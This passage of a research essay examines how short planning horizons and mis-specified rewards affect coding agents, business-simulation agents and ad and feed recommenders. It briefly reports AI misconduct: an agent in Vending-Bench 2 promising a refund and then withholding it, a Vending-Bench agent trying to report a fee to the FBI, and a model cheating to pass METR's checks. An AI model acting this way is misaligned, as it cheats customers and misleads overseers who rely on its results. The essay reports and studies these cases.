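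This is one example, and the program also had to do more at each checkpoint. Complexity per line rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, so most of the increase in complexity came from the function's length. The repetition is better evidence of neglect than the totals are, because the agent had several chances to remove it.

*SWE-CI* (2026) measures maintainability by whether later changes work. The 20 models tested, from eight providers, struggled to maintain a codebase's quality as it evolved, and often introduced regressions, where new changes broke things that had worked before. The measure suits the question of horizons because it uses the same standard as an ordinary test, whether the software works, but applies it again later.

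A falling success rate over a series of tasks doesn't prove that a coding agent's early code was bad. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that the result of a later task depends on both the task's difficulty and the code it starts from. If an agent completes 80% of first tasks and 50% of fifth tasks, the fifth tasks may simply be harder. The paper therefore uses a paired comparison to measure how an accepted change by an agent affects what later agents achieve.

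*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares agents that build on another agent's change with agents that build on a human's. Across four benchmarks and four frontier models, building on agent code more often lowered the success rate, though the size of the effect varied with the model and the type of task. The difference appeared after a single earlier change. The study excluded cases where the agent's first change had already solved the second problem, which may have removed some of the agents' most far-sighted work and made them look worse. It also had only agents build on the earlier code, and people might find different code hard to extend.

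Most of the difference didn't show up in standard measures of code quality. The clearest sign in the code was that agents' changes subtly altered how the program behaved. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), for example, uses automatic measures of complexity, duplication and rule violations to compare agents' changes with people's, but an agent could do well on all of those and still leave code that the next agent can't extend.

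Subtle changes in behaviour look more like misunderstandings than attempts to save effort now at the risk of problems later. The repeated blocks of code in *SlopCodeBench* are closer to a quick fix, but they could also come from poor design skills or from not knowing that more requests were coming. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that others will extend their code and giving them time to reorganise it. If later success improved, the agents had the skill but weren't using it; otherwise, a longer horizon probably wouldn't help.

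### Simulated businesses

A business has to spend money before it can earn any, so a simulated business can show whether an agent invests. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in the model's worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476.

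The records of the runs suggest that agents stopped ordering stock because they misread delivery dates, forgot orders or became stuck in irrelevant activity, although an agent that treated future sales as worthless would behave the same way. In one run, the agent assumed that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and the moment when the agent's memory filled up, so the breakdowns also differ from context anxiety.

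Final wealth is a poor measure of patience because it also depends on memory, pricing skill and luck. Individual purchases would be a better measure. If an agent with spare cash repeatedly refuses to pay $100 for stock that will certainly bring in $150 after 30 days, it is behaving as if its discount factor were below 0.987 per day. Researchers would have to make the sale certain, since a patient agent might also refuse stock that it expected to go unsold.

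A later version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Stock left at the end counts for nothing, so an agent should run it down in the last weeks, and doing so isn't a sign of impatience. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company that runs the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned an average of about $8,000. The model, which had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, had also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. If cheated customers stop buying, an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to pay refunds. Otherwise, cheating them increases the balance at any horizon, so the mistake is in the reward.

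### Longer tasks and the cost of a horizon error

*Vending-Bench* tested models that are now old, and agents have since taken on far longer jobs. METR's task time horizon, a measure of ability, is about a working week for recent models and is growing about tenfold a year.

Longer jobs make a given horizon error more harmful. At γ = 0.99 per step, a benefit at the end of a job keeps 82% of its weight if the job takes 20 steps, 37% if it takes 100, and less than 1% if it takes 500. A discount factor that did no visible harm in short jobs can therefore make an agent neglect the result of a long one. Longer jobs also give the agent more decisions to make before anyone inspects the work.

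METR's task time horizon doesn't reveal whether an agent plans over a different horizon than its designers intend. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can check, so a quick fix that passes the check scores the same as a lasting repair. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. That drop could reflect neglect of later maintenance as well as faults that matter immediately.

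A model's measured task time horizon also depends on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The larger figure is well outside the range in which METR trusts its test. An agent that cheats to pass a check is exploiting a fault in the reward, which it may do even if it does not discount the future.

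The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that the test then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction. Kinniment and colleagues have since updated the measurements using much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another source of error, the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. But if the estimates of human time were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the task time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

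Progress has been slower on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The article adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Developers who want quick feedback may therefore train on early signs of success. If those signs favour projects that show results soon, the specified horizon will be shortest for the tasks where long-term planning matters most.

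### Advertising experiments that ran for too short a time

Online companies can observe the effect of a short horizon more directly than developers of agents can, because they can randomly assign millions of people to different versions of a service and keep measuring the same outcome. If one version scores better after a week but worse after a year, the company had the right reward but measured it over too short a period. If the worse version scores higher at every date, the reward itself is wrong.

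Google's work on search advertising is an early example. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people may learn to ignore ads if too many of them are poor. Suppose extra ads increase revenue by 10% immediately, and people then become 15% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of its original level, a loss of 6.5%. A team relying on a one-week experiment would see only the initial gain and add the ads, but a longer experiment would show the loss.

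Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this learning by showing two randomly chosen groups of users different ads for a period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also compared users who saw the changed ads every day with users assigned to see them for a single day at a time.

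"Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business" (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that people clicked on ads less after seeing or clicking on poor ones, and more after good ones. It also presents a model that predicts this long-run effect from measurements available in a short experiment. Google used these findings to give ad quality more weight in its auctions and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The model works somewhat like approval in MONA, since it adds a forecast of later effects to an early score. It can fail in the same way if users begin to respond differently from those in the original experiments.

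This was a horizon error by the people choosing between versions of the system. Even if each version had ranked ads perfectly for its own objective, Google would have kept the wrong one if it had compared them after a week. Krueger and colleagues' population experiments showed the opposite effect, with outer selection giving a longer horizon to learners that had none.

Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) ran a longer test on the Pandora music service, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. They divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. More ads led people to listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. The outcome was listening time throughout, so the difference is due to the length of the experiment. Listening time wasn't all that mattered to the company,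 though, because extra ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version.

Facebook's data scientists reported an even clearer reversal in 2022, from a trial of notifications. People who received far fewer notifications used the app less at first, but their use recovered over the following months and after about a year was higher than the control group's. A team that had judged the trial in its first weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications.

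Without control groups, the companies couldn't have drawn these conclusions. Facebook use might have risen over the year because of a new feature or an election, and Google's revenue changed for many reasons besides the number of ads. Anyone who sees a deployed agent's results worsen over several months faces the same difficulty, because the agent may have neglected the future or the work may have become harder.

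### Recommendations that people regret

A longer experiment doesn't help if the company is measuring the wrong thing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. Someone may keep watching videos because they are good or because they are hard to resist. A platform that sees only how long the person watches can't tell which, and may favour videos that the person would, on reflection, rather avoid.

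Suppose a person watches one version of a video app for 30 minutes a day and values all of it, but would watch another version for an hour a day and regret most of it. The second version gets more watch time in a one-day test. It also gets more over a full year if the person keeps using it for more than about six months. Measuring for longer corrects the choice only if regret eventually makes people leave. Many people keep returning to things they regret, and for them the fault is in the reward rather than the measurement period.

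Field evidence suggests that the problem is common. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. Letting participants set limits on their future use reduced it by about 16%. Using data from the whole experiment, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A recommender that treats every extra minute as a benefit would count this use as a success. The hyperbolic models discussed earlier could explain part of this use, so an error about users' time preferences can cause an error in the system's reward.

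Some feeds select posts that people don't want even as they read them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter, now X, with the most recent posts from accounts that each user followed. The algorithm favoured angry political posts and hostility towards the other side, but users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Users gave these opinions straight after reading the posts, so a difference in horizon wouldn't explain the mismatch, which arose because the algorithm used engagement as a stand-in for what people valued.

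Even a randomised experiment can miss a lasting effect if it begins after the effect has built up. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the switch. A company that tested its recommender only by turning it off for a few weeks could wrongly conclude that the recommender had not influenced its users.

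A company that tests a coding agent by replacing it for a month would face the same problem. The new agent would inherit the old one's code, so its results would partly reflect the old agent's shortcuts. A fair test would start both agents on identical copies of the codebase, give them the same requests for several months, and then have the same programmers extend each copy.
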